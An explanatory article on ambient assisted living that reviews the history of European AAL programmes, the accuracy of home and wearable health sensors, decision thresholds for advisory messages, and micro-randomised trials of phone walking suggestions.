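# Ambient assisted living with low-accuracy sensors: health services that advise rather than decide

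## Ambient assisted living and the idea of a system that only advises

Ambient assisted living (AAL) is the use of sensors, software and services, in the home or on the body, to support daily life, mainly for older or disabled people. Examples include a pendant with an alarm button, a motion detector in a hallway, a pressure pad under a mattress, a smartwatch, and a tablet that shows its owner a weekly health summary. European funders later adopted the name "active assisted living", which has the same abbreviation. AAL aims to let people live safely in their own homes for longer and to reduce the work of relatives, carers and health services.

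Many of these devices are low-accuracy sensors, meaning that their readings alone are not reliable enough for diagnosis or treatment. Engineers judge that reliability against a reference method, the accepted clinical measurement of the same thing, such as an arm cuff for blood pressure. A service with a low-accuracy sensor can still provide an advisory output, a message that suggests an action and leaves the choice to the person who receives it. It is hard to say how accurate the sensor must be for such advice to be worth giving, because that depends on what people do with the message and what they conclude when no message comes.

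### From ambient intelligence to the AAL programmes

AAL grew out of ambient intelligence, a vision of homes and public places full of electronics that recognise the people in them and respond. Consultants working with the electronics company Philips coined the term "ambient intelligence" in the late 1990s. According to *Ambient Intelligence*, a special issue from the European research consortium ERCIM, a group advising the European Commission on information technology research took up the idea in a 1999 vision statement, and it then appeared throughout the Commission's research plans for 2000 and 2001.

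The advisory group also wanted stories about life in such a world. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) supplied four. In one of them, a businesswoman named Maria comes out of a rough sales meeting and finds a message from her cardio-monitor warning her to rest. She puts a concert on the video wall of her hotel room and pours a large gin and tonic. The scene depicts an advisory system some years before such products existed, and it is fairly realistic because Maria does roughly what she likes with the warning. Readers never learn whether the monitor was right.

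The European Union agreed in *Decision No 742/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) to put up to €150 million into a joint research programme of 20 member states with Israel, Norway and Switzerland. The programme aimed to produce technology for "ageing well at home, in the community, and at work" and to reduce the cost of health and social care. *Decision No 554/2014/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) continued it as Active and Assisted Living, with up to €175 million more. By then, an expert panel had praised the first programme but wanted projects to involve users much earlier.

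The programme, which is now closing, funded more than 300 projects, and about 40% of them worked on monitoring and alert systems, according to the AAL Programme's *AAL Impact Assessment 2026* (2026). The percentage is approximate because evaluators used language models to sort some 30,000 project documents, with experts checking the output. According to the AAL Programme's *AAL Legacy* page, early projects used motion detectors and pressure pads for basic monitoring and emergency alerts, and by 2021 many included predictive software that learns a person's routine and looks for early signs of frailty or illness.

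GoodBrother's *Audio- and Video-based AAL Applications* (2022), a white paper from a European research network on privacy in assisted living, starts its history with the alarm pendants of the 1990s. These failed when the owner forgot to wear one or could not press the button. Engineers then added sensors that raise an alarm automatically, for example when there is a gas leak, and later combined many sensors into systems meant to catch trouble before it happens. Each step required less of the user and moved more of the judgement into software. A person who presses a pendant has already decided that something is wrong, whereas a program that predicts frailty has to infer it from weeks of indirect signals and can be mistaken in ways that a button press cannot.

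### From a motion detector to a message

*Ambient Sensors for Elderly Care and Independent Living* (Uddin, Khaksar and Torresen, 2018) surveyed the sensors that researchers had been installing in homes, mostly in small studies. The usual choice was passive infrared sensors, cheap motion detectors that respond to heat and register movement in a room but cannot tell who moved. Cameras can recognise activities and falls, pressure sensors show whether someone is in a bed or chair, and microphones pick up the clatter of dishes or the sound of a person falling. Wearable devices add heart rate and step counts. GoodBrother divides any such installation into a sensing layer, an understanding layer of algorithms that interpret the data, and an interaction layer through which the user receives feedback.

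Great Northern Haven is a development of 16 purpose-built apartments in Dundalk, Ireland. Older people have lived in 15 of them since June 2010, and the other is for demonstrations and tests. *An Integrated Home-Based Self-Management System to support the Wellbeing of Older Adults*, by Doyle, Kealy and colleagues, describes around 100 sensors in each home, on windows, doors, light switches, heating and electricity, as well as three motion detectors. The project returned information to the residents themselves, whereas most comparable projects of the time sent their findings to clinicians or carers.

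A sensor's signal goes through several steps of processing before it can inform advice. When a resident moves in the bedroom, the motion detector there switches its output from 0 to 1. It switches back ten seconds after the last movement. Software subtracts those ten seconds and adds up the minutes of real movement to produce a feature, a number that summarises raw data. A second program compares the detectors in the bedroom, hallway and living room to work out where the resident is. A model of sleep, in this case a set of rules, then searches for long stretches in the bedroom. It takes bedtime to be the start of the first period of ten minutes or more in which movement stays under a threshold, and uses the last such period to find the time of rising. It then subtracts the disturbances in between to estimate time in bed.

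The plan was to combine this estimate with the resident's own answers and show a sleep score in an iPad application called YourWellness. The resident would then decide whether to act on it, for example by going to bed earlier or drinking less coffee.

Errors can enter at every step. The standard detectors did not cover most of the kitchen. The movement count works only when one person is at home, because a visitor's movements can be mistaken for restlessness in the resident. A person who lies awake without moving appears to the system to be asleep. When the team tried the method on five people wearing wrist activity monitors, the estimate for one older man was 43 minutes off. Doyle and colleagues therefore kept the sensor-based sleep estimates out of the feedback while they went on testing them.

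The advice residents did receive was based mainly on their own reports of mood, sleep and social contact, supplemented by readings from a connected blood pressure monitor and scales. The application displayed a wheel with one segment for each aspect of wellbeing. Green meant that no action was necessary, amber that the resident should act on a low score, and red that the matter was urgent. Amber was the innovation, because telecare had concentrated on emergencies. The team wanted "orange flags", signs that something is changing and may need attention, such as a person going out less than usual. Short messages accompanied the colours, such as advice to take a 30-minute walk each day, or to nap before 5 p.m. or not at all.

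After four months, the residents said they read the messages regularly and thought well of them, but not all followed the advice. Some who were already active saw no reason to do more, and one said the messages had "reinforced my confidence in what I was already doing". Another resident enjoyed answering the daily questions at first but later found them a chore. These opinions come from a small group who knew the researchers well. Doyle and colleagues had not yet measured whether the feedback changed anyone's behaviour or health.

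### Four kinds of output

A system can do more with a reading than make a suggestion. For example, a woman who lives alone might have a pressure pad under her mattress. At 3:10 a.m., the pad stops detecting her weight for the third time that night.

The simplest use of this is to display the reading. Her tablet shows "out of bed: 3 times" at breakfast, and she interprets it herself. The software could instead compare the night with her previous month, tell her she has been getting up more than usual, and suggest having her last cup of tea before six. If the pad stays empty for forty minutes, an alert can go to her daughter or to a nurse at a telecare centre, who decides whether to ring. The pad can also trigger an action without anyone making a decision, such as switching on the hall light as she gets up.

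Suppose the pad was wrong because it had slipped and lost contact while she slept. The displayed reading puzzles her for a moment. The suggestion leads her to give up her evening cup of tea, perhaps for weeks. The alert wakes her daughter, who cannot see the bed and has no good way to discount the message without calling. The hall light wastes a little electricity. The harm from an error therefore depends on what the action is and whether the person who gets the message can check it against anything else, not only on the degree of automation.

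*50 questions on Active Assisted Living technologies* (Florez-Revuelta, Ake-Kob et al., 2024), a booklet for the general public, gives everyday examples of the same outputs: a water bottle that reminds its owner to drink, a fall detector that calls a carer, and a stove that turns itself off when left unattended. Real products often combine these outputs. A displayed reading becomes close to a suggestion when a designer colours it amber. At Great Northern Haven, an outside triage service also monitored blood pressure and weight, so a resident could ignore the wheel while a professional was looking at the same numbers.

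### Counting right and wrong messages

Researchers assess a system's messages by counting its successes and errors against a reference method. In an invented example, bed sensors run for 1,000 nights across a group of homes, and the software sends a message whenever it classifies a night as badly disturbed. The reference method finds that 50 of the nights were badly disturbed.

| | Disturbed night | Undisturbed night | Total |
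|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No message | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The *base rate* is how common the condition is among the people or days being monitored, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

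The user cares whether the message on the screen this morning is true. The *positive predictive value* is the probability that the condition is present when the system has flagged it. Here, 40 of the 135 messages are correct, so the value is about 30%. About seven in ten messages are wrong, even though the system classifies nine in ten undisturbed nights correctly, because undisturbed nights far outnumber disturbed ones. In homes where 200 nights in 1,000 are disturbed, the same sensors produce 160 correct messages and 80 false ones, which raises the positive predictive value to 67%.

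A *likelihood ratio* is the factor by which an alert, or its absence, changes the odds that the condition is present. For a message, it is the sensitivity divided by the share of undisturbed nights that trigger a false alarm, 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. The odds of a disturbed night start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A message multiplies them by 8, giving odds of 8 to 19, which is the same 30% probability as before. Silence is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22, and it lowers the probability from 5% to just over 1%. The ratio is the same in the homes with 200 disturbed nights, but the probability there starts at 20%, so silence lowers it only to about 5%.

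Two kinds of human error add to the sensor's own errors. Over-reliance is trusting a system's alerts, or the absence of alerts, more than its accuracy warrants. False reassurance is wrongly taking the absence of an alert as a sign of good health.

### The argument from the freedom to ignore

Home sensors can be worth using despite their modest accuracy because they can monitor people for years. Polysomnography, the reference method for sleep, records brain activity, muscle tone, eye movements, heart rate and breathing. It is expensive and too intrusive to live with for a year, and people often sleep unnaturally while wired up to it. A motion detector can stay on the wall for a decade. It is less precise on any one night, but it may partly make up for this by showing changes over months. Doyle and colleagues accept this trade-off between accuracy and what is practical in a real home.

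The trade-off seems even easier when a system only gives advice. The argument is that the user is the last check on such a system. People will act on the suggestions that make sense to them and ignore the rest, so a sensor that would be unacceptable for diagnosis can be good enough for advice. This may well be correct for a prompt to take a walk, but the argument depends on three assumptions, and a product can meet any two of them and still fail the third.

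**The harm from a wrong suggestion depends on what it recommends and who receives it.** In the table, 95 people-nights produce a needless message, which does little harm if it recommends less tea in the evening. A reminder to drink more water is harmless for most people but bad advice for someone whose doctor has restricted their fluids because of heart failure. Needless messages also use up patience, and a user who has learned to skip them will skip the useful ones.

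The freedom to ignore advice protects people only when they have some independent knowledge of what is being measured, but sensors are most useful when people lack that knowledge. The active residents in Dundalk knew how much they walked, so they set aside advice that did not apply to them. It is less clear that people can judge advice about sleep. One older woman in the five-person test reported spending 12.75 hours in bed, while the motion sensors gave 9.7 and the wrist monitor 9.4. Some of the gap may be real, because her answer described the past month and the devices covered only four nights. Still, a person whose own impression differs from two instruments by three hours is poorly placed to tell which morning's score is wrong.

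**Nobody treats silence as an all-clear.** This may be the hardest of the three to secure, because peace of mind is much of what AAL offers. "With alarms and sensors you're not frightened," said one resident of Great Northern Haven, where a monitoring service was on call around the clock. Yet 10 of the 50 disturbed nights in the table pass without a message, and the user's freedom to ignore advice is no help on those nights. Silence can also mean that the equipment is broken. Over three years, one motion detector in Dundalk stopped reporting altogether, and the team lost data when its Windows machines restarted automatically to install updates. A design can make matters worse by using words or colours to represent the absence of a warning. On the YourWellness wheel, a segment without a warning turned green, which meant that the resident had no need to act.

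## How accurate home sensors are, and when that is enough to give advice

How often a service sends a wrong message, or fails to send a needed one, depends first on what the sensor measures. A current smartwatch can measure a runner's heart rate to within a few percent, yet its estimate of the energy used can be off by almost half. Most published accuracy figures come from healthy adults in laboratories, who are easier to measure than the older people AAL is meant for.

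Validation studies usually report a mean absolute percentage error, the average size of a device's errors regardless of direction. Limits of agreement are more useful for advising individuals. They give the range that contains about 95% of the differences between the device and the reference method, and this range can be very wide even when the average error is small.

### Heart rate, steps and energy use at the wrist

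Watches and wristbands measure heart rate by photoplethysmography, in which a lamp shines into the wrist and a detector registers how the reflected light changes as blood flow under the skin varies with each pulse. They count steps with an accelerometer, which senses movement. They do not measure energy use directly, so software estimates it from movement, heart rate and facts about the wearer such as age and weight. The reference method for energy use analyses the oxygen and carbon dioxide in a person's breath.

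*Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers* (Hogue, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies published between 2002 and 2025. In recent devices, errors were often under 5% for heart rate and for step counts during steady walking, but estimates of energy use were still 10–40% off. These are only typical figures, because the studies differed too much in devices, activities and statistics to pool. Some results were far worse, such as a mean step error of 42% for the Apple Watch 2.

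An average can also hide large errors for a few people. In *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements*, Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026) had 34 healthy adults run to exhaustion on a treadmill wearing a Google Pixel Watch 3 and a chest strap that records the heart's electrical signal. The watch's mean heart rate error was 2.7%, but the limits of agreement ran from 24 beats per minute too low to 20 too high. Much of that spread came from two runners, whose errors reached 61 beats per minute. Without them, the limits narrowed to about 12 below and 8 above. Wearers have no way of knowing whether their own readings are as inaccurate as those two runners' were. For energy use, the mean error was 15%, but participants' individual errors ranged from 2% to 49%.

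Heart rate at rest is easier to measure. *Laboratory comparison of consumer-grade and research-established wearables* (2025) reports that a Withings wristband had a mean error of at most 4% while people sat or stood, and 7–12% while they used a treadmill.

Step counters have the opposite weakness, because they work best on a brisk, regular stride. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 earlier reviews. One reported that a Fitbit One recorded no steps for people walking at 0.3–0.5 metres per second. Another found that devices overcounted at speeds below 1 metre per second. Kaplan and colleagues ran their search in early 2023, so the devices are old and newer software may do better. But Hogue and colleagues warn that companies develop and test much of this software on healthy people's movements, and that tremor, a weak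 arm swing or a walking aid may make it less accurate. A service that prompts people to walk when their step count is low may therefore prompt a frail person who has been shuffling around the house all morning.

### Blood oxygen

A watch estimates blood oxygen from how blood absorbs different colours of light, which depends on how much oxygen the blood carries. Most healthy people have readings in the high nineties, so a device that always displayed 97% would do well in an ordinary test. Researchers therefore learn more about a watch's accuracy by testing it while someone's oxygen is lowered.

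*Performance of Wearable Pulse Oximetry During Controlled Hypoxia Induction* (Jiang, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared an Apple Watch Series 7 and a clinical fingertip oximeter with arterial blood samples from nine healthy adults aged 19 to 28. The volunteers breathed through a mask while a machine reduced their oxygen in steps. Only 32% of attempted watch readings came within two percentage points of the blood sample, against 49% for the fingertip device. When the true value was below 88%, the study's threshold for dangerously low oxygen, 85% of the watch's readings were too high. The average error in that range was five points upward, so someone whose oxygen had fallen to 87% could easily see a reading of 92%.

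Other tests have found watches more accurate. Jiang and colleagues cite a test of the older Series 6 in 50 healthy adults that found a typical error of 2.2 points, compared with 4.6 in their own study. *Accuracy of wearable smartwatch for measuring blood pressure and oxygen saturation* (2026) found that a commercial smartwatch met the international standard for oxygen readings at every altitude tested, but not the standard for blood pressure. Jiang and colleagues tested only nine volunteers, too few to establish the size of the error. The direction of the error is more worrying, because a reading that is too high can hide low oxygen.

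The reference method also affects the result. The watch read too high 56% of the time when compared with arterial blood, but 17% of the time in an earlier study by the same team that used the fingertip oximeter as the standard. The fingertip oximeter also tends to read high, which would have hidden some of the watch's errors, and the earlier patients' oxygen had not fallen as far.

### Radar for breathing and heart rate

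Radar can measure breathing and heart rate without touching the body. A unit on the ceiling or at the foot of the bed sends out radio waves and detects tiny body movements from the reflections. According to *Development of remote radar based vital sign acquisition* (2026), the first report of the method, in 1975, described a cat's breathing, and most later tests took place in laboratories on healthy volunteers. Breathing moves the body surface by 1–5 millimetres and a heartbeat by roughly half a millimetre or less, so heart rate is much harder to measure. In *An emotion recognition dataset using millimeter wave radar and physiological reference signals* (2026), the average heart rate error was 2.8 beats per minute in people asked to sit still and watch film clips.

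Szmola, Hornig and colleagues (2025), in *Radar Multiple Bin Selection for Breathing and Heart Rate Monitoring*, tested radar against polysomnography in 49 people with recent strokes (median age 68) as they slept on a hospital ward. The radar separates reflections by distance, so the feet, belly and chest fall into different distance slices. One version of the software took the heart rate from the single best slice and produced a figure 82% of the time, with an average error of 4.0 beats per minute. A stricter version combined only slices whose signal had the shape of a heartbeat, and gave no figure when none qualified. Its average error was 0.8 beats per minute, but it produced a heart rate only 20% of the time.

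The stricter version uses abstention, which means it gives no result when it is too uncertain. Abstention made the remaining readings far more accurate but greatly reduced coverage. The researchers had already removed restless periods before running either version, which cut 394 hours of night recordings to 244. The strict version therefore supplied a heart rate for roughly 49 of the 394 hours, or one hour in eight. That may be enough to estimate someone's usual resting heart rate, but it would probably miss a change at four in the morning. The trade-off was milder for breathing. The strict version had an average error of 0.4 breaths per minute and covered 73% of the time, compared with 0.9 breaths per minute and 93% for the other version.

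### Motion detectors and daily activities

A passive infrared sensor registers only movement, so software has to infer what the person was doing, usually with help from other sensors. *Unlocking the potential of smartphone and ambient sensors for ADL detection* (Stojchevska, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attempt to distinguish six household tasks, including cooking, sweeping and taking medication, by combining a phone's movement data with a room location from infrared detectors. The software's accuracy did not exceed 50%.

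Stojchevska and colleagues' own study was closer to ordinary life. Each of 31 people spent a day in a house fitted with sensors, followed their own routine and logged their activities in an app. A phone, usually on a cord around the neck, recorded movement. Beacons and a small body-worn sensor identified which room the person was in, which is roughly what infrared detectors can do in a home with one occupant. The software was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. Across twelve categories of activity, the software scored 72% using phone movement alone and 79% with the room added.

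The average combines very different results for different activities. When the software used room location, balanced accuracy was 98% for showering and 94% for using the toilet, but only 62% for eating. People do few things in a shower, but they eat at the same tables where they work, and the software often confused meals with using a computer. The study's sensitivity and specificity figures imply that detecting toilet use multiplies the odds that it is happening by about 16. Detecting eating multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, which adds almost no information. The poor accuracy for eating is a serious gap because healthcare experts helped choose the activities as ones where changes can signal problems such as poor nutrition. The study also included no older people.

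### Why the same sensor does worse at home

Movement interferes with almost every sensor. It shifts a watch against the skin and hides the heartbeat in a radar signal. Posture also affects accuracy. In *Transforming Sleep Monitoring* (2025), a ceiling radar measured breathing rate with 90% accuracy when the chest faced it and 86% when the person sat up. Jiang and colleagues fitted the watch tightly and in the right place, and their volunteers lay on a stretcher and kept their arm still for the 15 seconds that each oxygen reading took. At home, nobody checks the strap, and if it is loose the optical sensor can lose contact with the skin.

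Skin tone affects optical sensors because melanin absorbs part of their light. Two of the reviews that Kaplan and colleagues collected found heart rate readings less accurate in people with darker skin, and noted that red light may reduce the problem because melanin absorbs less of it. Recent studies often include too few people with darker skin to show how large the effect is. None of Lambe and colleagues' 34 participants were in the two darkest of the six standard skin tone categories, and none of Jiang and colleagues' nine were in the darkest.

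Data can also go missing when they matter most. The Apple Watch in the oxygen study gave no reading in 8% of attempts overall and 9% of those in which oxygen was low. Software can then report missing data as a good result. In *Integrated technologies of care*, Contreras, Saied and colleagues sent seven adults through a scripted routine in a mock home in Edinburgh. One rule required anyone leaving home to have had a normal hydration reading first. In one run, the door camera failed to register the person leaving. With no departure recorded, the rule could not be broken, so the system recorded a pass. The person's hydration reading was in fact normal, but the system would have recorded a pass with any reading.

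The Edinburgh system also assumes that one person lives in the home, so a visitor can cause errors, as at Great Northern Haven. Wearable devices avoid this problem if the resident remembers to put them on.

Few studies directly measure how much accuracy drops from laboratory to home, partly because so few take place in homes. Nine of the reviews in Kaplan and colleagues' collection gave enough detail to classify the settings of 170 studies, and only 34 of these (20%) took place entirely in everyday conditions. Stojchevska and colleagues give some idea of the gap. Software that recognises basic activities such as walking and sitting has scored above 97% on scripted recordings, whereas another team's best model reached 75% on recordings from people's ordinary lives. These results come from different models and use different scores, so the comparison is rough. Reference data are also less reliable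 in ordinary life. Some participants in the sensor house logged preparing food and going to the toilet as a single block of time, so some of the software's apparent errors may be errors in the log.

Even a good study of a sensor in homes goes out of date when the maker changes the sensor or its software. Lambe and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers have validated fewer than 5% of the measurements that consumer wearables offer.

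### The advice threshold

Whether a sensor is accurate enough depends on what its messages recommend. Suppose that following a piece of advice brings a benefit B if the condition is present and a cost C if it is absent, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the condition is present, the expected gain from following the advice is pB − (1 − p)C. This is greater than zero when

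p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the advice threshold. When a sensor has just raised an alert, p is the sensor's positive predictive value. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so a designer can set it without putting a price on health, for example by judging that one useful reminder is worth twenty needless ones.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the formula in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975) for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), they added the option of ordering a test first. A test is worth doing only when the probability of disease is in a middle range. Below that range, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above it, the doctor should treat without testing, because in both cases no likely result would change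 the decision.

Meteorologists had already reached the same rule in their cost-loss model, which Thompson and Brier set out in *The Economic Utility of Weather Forecasts* (1955). A fruit grower can pay K to heat an orchard or risk losing a crop worth L to frost. Heating is worthwhile when the probability of frost exceeds K/L. If heating costs 100 and the crop is worth 1,000, the grower should heat the orchard at any probability above 10%, even though most of those nights may be frost-free. The benefit B of heating on a frosty night is L − K and the cost C on a mild night is K, so C/(B + C) equals K/L.

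Meteorologists also judge a forecast by how much it improves on the best policy available without one, which is either to take precautions every night or never to take them. Similarly, it is useful to compare a home sensor's advice with a reminder that comes every day regardless of the data.

### A month of messages about water

In a hypothetical example, an older woman drinks too little on 10% of days. A sensor that flags these days has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. In 100 days, it flags 7 of the 10 days when she drinks too little and 18 of the other 90, so its positive predictive value is 7/25, or 28%.

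The first candidate message is "drink some water". A needless glass is a small nuisance, so C/B might be 1/20, which puts the threshold at 1/21, or about 5%. The message passes easily. The second is "see a doctor". A needless appointment takes time and money and causes worry, so C/B might be 1/2 and the threshold 33%. This message fails with the same sensor on the same day.

Over 30 days, the woman can expect 2.1 true alerts and 5.4 false ones, while 0.9 dry days pass without an alert. The table compares this with other ways of sending the water message. One unit is the burden of drinking one needless glass, so a glass on a dry day is worth 20 units. The last column assumes that she follows half the messages and that the attention each message takes is a burden of half a unit.

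| When the message comes | Messages in 30 days | Net benefit if she follows every message | Net benefit if she follows half, with attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every day | 30 | 33 | 1.5 |
| When the sensor raises an alert | 7.5 | 36.6 | 14.6 |
| On dry days only (perfect sensor) | 3 | 60 | 28.5 |

If she follows every message and reading them is no burden, the sensor is only slightly better than a daily reminder, such as a note on the kettle. The advice is so little trouble that it is worth giving on any day with at least a 5% chance of being dry, and an average day has a 10% chance. The sensor therefore helps only if it can identify days when the chance is below 5%. It just does so, because a day without an alert has a 4% chance of being dry. If its sensitivity were 60%, that chance would be 5.3%, and a daily reminder would be better. That case falls in Pauker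 and Kassirer's upper range, in which the doctor treats without testing.

Restating the rule as a likelihood ratio helps with more burdensome advice. An alert justifies the advice if its likelihood ratio exceeds C/B multiplied by the odds against the condition. The odds against a dry day are 9 to 1, so "see a doctor" needs a ratio above 4.5. The invented sensor's ratio is only 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. Raising its specificity from 80% to 85% would lift the ratio to 4.7 and the positive predictive value to 34%, just enough to justify the advice. If only one day in a hundred were dry, the same message would need a ratio above 49.5, so detectors for rare events such as falls must be extremely specific.

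### What happens when people ignore the message

The last column of the table uses a longer formula. If a is the probability that the user follows a message and m is the cost of the attention it takes, then each message is worth

a × [pB − (1 − p)C] − m.

Each message burdens the user by m whether or not she acts on it, so the threshold rises to (C + m/a) / (B + C). With the table's values, it goes from about 5% to 9.5%. The daily reminder, which has a 10% chance of being right, is now almost worthless, while the sensor keeps a clear advantage because it sends a quarter as many messages. Most of the sensor's benefit in this example comes from interrupting her less often. If she followed only one message in ten, each of the sensor's alerts would be worth roughly nothing.

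Letting people ignore imprecise advice helps to justify it only if they follow correct alerts more often than false ones. Under the same formula, ignoring messages at random makes an expected loss smaller but can never turn it into a gain. "See a doctor" has a negative expected value at 28%, and it stays negative however rarely she follows it. But suppose she can sometimes tell that she feels unwell, and so follows 60% of the correct alerts and 30% of the false ones. The doctor message then has a small positive value, provided it takes little of her attention. A sensor can therefore be less accurate when it measures something people can partly feel, which may not be true of a blood oxygen level of 87%.

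In practice, a also falls as needless messages use up the user's patience, which a calculation with fixed values does not capture.

### Where the sum breaks

The inputs are often poorly known. Kaplan and colleagues found one review that reported the Apple Watch's sensitivity for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, as high as 98% and another that reported it as low as 41%. If the invented water sensor's specificity fell from 80% in the laboratory to 60% at home, its positive predictive value would drop to 16%. The water message would still be worth sending, but not if the designer had greatly overestimated B, which is usually a guess. If a timely glass of water is worth a tenth of what the designer supposed, C/B is 1/2, the threshold is 33%, and the water message fails as well.

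Errors also tend to fall repeatedly on the same person. The average of 5.4 false alerts a month could mean a few for everyone, or one nearly every day for some people and almost none for the rest. The Edinburgh study included a real hydration sensor, a cushion with four antennas that send radio waves into the body and measure the reflection. Contreras and colleagues based its dehydration cut-off on earlier tests in which people fasted and then drank measured amounts of water. They warn that the cut-off is not a clinical threshold, that body composition and clothing may shift the readings, and that the sensor would need to be calibrated for each user. Without calibration, someone whose normal reading lies on the wrong side of the cut-off would get the message every time they sat down.

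Reserving more demanding advice, such as seeing a doctor, for repeated alerts is sensible, but it works less well when the sensor repeats its errors. If a dry spell lasts two days and the sensor's errors on those days are independent, a second alert in a row raises the probability of a dry spell from 28% to 58%, well above the threshold for advising a doctor's visit. But the second alert adds no information if false alerts come from something that persists across both days, such as a thick cardigan.

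The most dangerous failure comes from using one value of C for everybody. An extra glass can harm someone with heart failure who is on restricted fluids. Drinking more than the kidneys can excrete can also dilute the sodium in the blood to a dangerous level, which is why Contreras and colleagues gave their cushion a second cut-off for too much water. Suppose that one user in twenty is on restricted fluids, and that a needless glass does that person 100 units of harm instead of 1. The average harm across all users is then about 6 units and the threshold rises to 23%, which a sensor with a positive predictive value of 28% still exceeds. For the restricted user, the threshold is 83%, because each needless glass does five times as much harm as a needed one does good. No plausible improvement in the sensor would make the message suitable for both groups. The designer has to ask about heart failure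 and fluid limits before the first reminder, and turn the reminders off for anyone who says yes unless their doctor agrees to them.

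## Walking suggestions users could ignore: the HeartSteps trial

A suggestion to take a short walk is harmless for most people, and they can tell without a sensor that they have been sitting for an hour. The argument that users are free to ignore advice should therefore hold here if it holds anywhere. HeartSteps, a phone app from a team of US university researchers, gave this kind of advice to inactive adults, who also wore an activity tracker on the wrist. Walking suggestions proposed a walk of two to five minutes, and anti-sedentary suggestions proposed a minute or two of movement, such as standing up or stretching. The app tailored each message to the person's location, the weather, the time of day and the day of the week.

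HeartSteps is a just-in-time adaptive intervention, a program that uses current data about a person to decide when to offer support and what to offer. Such a program can help people who would never think to open an app and ask for advice. But it has to interrupt them, and people respond less to a prompt the more often they get it, an effect psychologists call habituation.

### How a micro-randomised trial works

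The HeartSteps team used a micro-randomised trial, in which software randomly sends or withholds a message, repeatedly for each participant. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. An ordinary trial would give the app to half the participants and compare the two groups some weeks later, which can show whether the whole app helps but not whether the suggestions do.

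Each participant chose five decision points a day, for the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. The team had considered a decision point every minute but settled on these five times because step counts in earlier data from employed people varied most around them, which left the most room to change them.

At each decision point, the software checked whether the participant was available. It sent nothing if the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving, was walking or running, or had finished a bout of activity within the last 90 seconds. Participants could also switch suggestions off for up to eight hours. If the person was available, the software had a 30% chance of sending a walking suggestion, a 30% chance of sending an anti-sedentary suggestion, and a 40% chance of sending nothing. The tracker counted steps for the next 30 minutes.

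The half hour was a compromise. Someone who sees a message may need more than five or even fifteen minutes to act on it, but over a full hour, normal variation in walking could hide the effect of a short walk.

The effect of a suggestion is the difference between the average step count after a suggestion and the average after an available decision point without one. Suggestions are assigned at random, so the two sets of moments should be alike in everything else, such as the weather or the person's workload. Each person has 210 decision points over six weeks. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) gives a total of 7,770 for 37 participants, and this large number is why such a small trial can detect a modest effect. However, the trial can record a gain even when someone's total for the day has not changed, for example if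 a message prompts them to walk at lunchtime and they then skip their usual evening walk.

### Results of the first trial

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja et al., 2019) reports on a six-week trial with 44 adults, 37 of whom are in the analysis by Qian and colleagues. On average, a suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by 14%, from 253 to 288. The increase was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06), with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 31%.

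Walking suggestions did better, increasing step counts by 24%, or 59 steps. Anti-sedentary suggestions had no detectable effect, but step counts were a poor test of them, because a person could follow the advice completely by standing up and stretching, without taking a step.

The effect also shrank quickly. At the start of the study, a suggestion of either type raised the step count by 66% (167 steps), and a walking suggestion more than doubled it, adding 271 steps. By the midpoint, a suggestion of either type raised it by 16%. These figures come from fitting a straight line to the decline. The line reaches zero after about four weeks and then turns negative, which would mean that suggestions had begun to discourage walking, but this is probably an artefact of using a straight line. The trial is good evidence that the effect declined steeply, but it doesn't establish where the decline ends.

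### Longer trials with older and less healthy people

Two later trials used the same method for six months in people who had more to gain. VALENTINE sent text messages to heart patients in a rehabilitation programme (Atluri and colleagues, 2026, *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*). The myBPmyLife study sent phone notifications about activity and salt to people with high blood pressure. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) gives its results. The average age in both trials was about 60.

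| Trial | People analysed | Length | Messages a day | Change in steps after a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps (Klasnja and colleagues) | 37 | 6 weeks | up to 3 on average | +14% over 30 minutes (+66% at the start) |
| VALENTINE (Atluri and colleagues) | 108 | 6 months | 0.9 | In the first month, +17% with a Fitbit and +10% with an Apple Watch (not significant), over 60 minutes |
| myBPmyLife (Golbus and colleagues) | 287 | 6 months | 1.0, half of them about activity | +1% over 60 minutes (not significant) |

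The largest trial found essentially no effect on step counts. Its confidence interval rules out an average gain of more than about 4%, or 18 steps in the hour measured. Participants were already walking about 7,400 steps a day, so they may have had little room to improve. The notifications raised step counts by 4% among less active participants, but this was an exploratory result, and VALENTINE found no such difference.

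After six months, the people with the whole myBPmyLife package, which also included an app for setting goals and tracking progress, did take more steps: 489 more a day than a control group with only a smartwatch and a blood pressure monitor. The notifications are unlikely to have caused this. Each participant received about one activity notification every two days, so each notification would have had to add around 1,000 steps after the hour in which the researchers measured its effect. The app's goals and feedback are a more plausible cause. Even with the extra steps, systolic blood pressure fell no further than in the control group.

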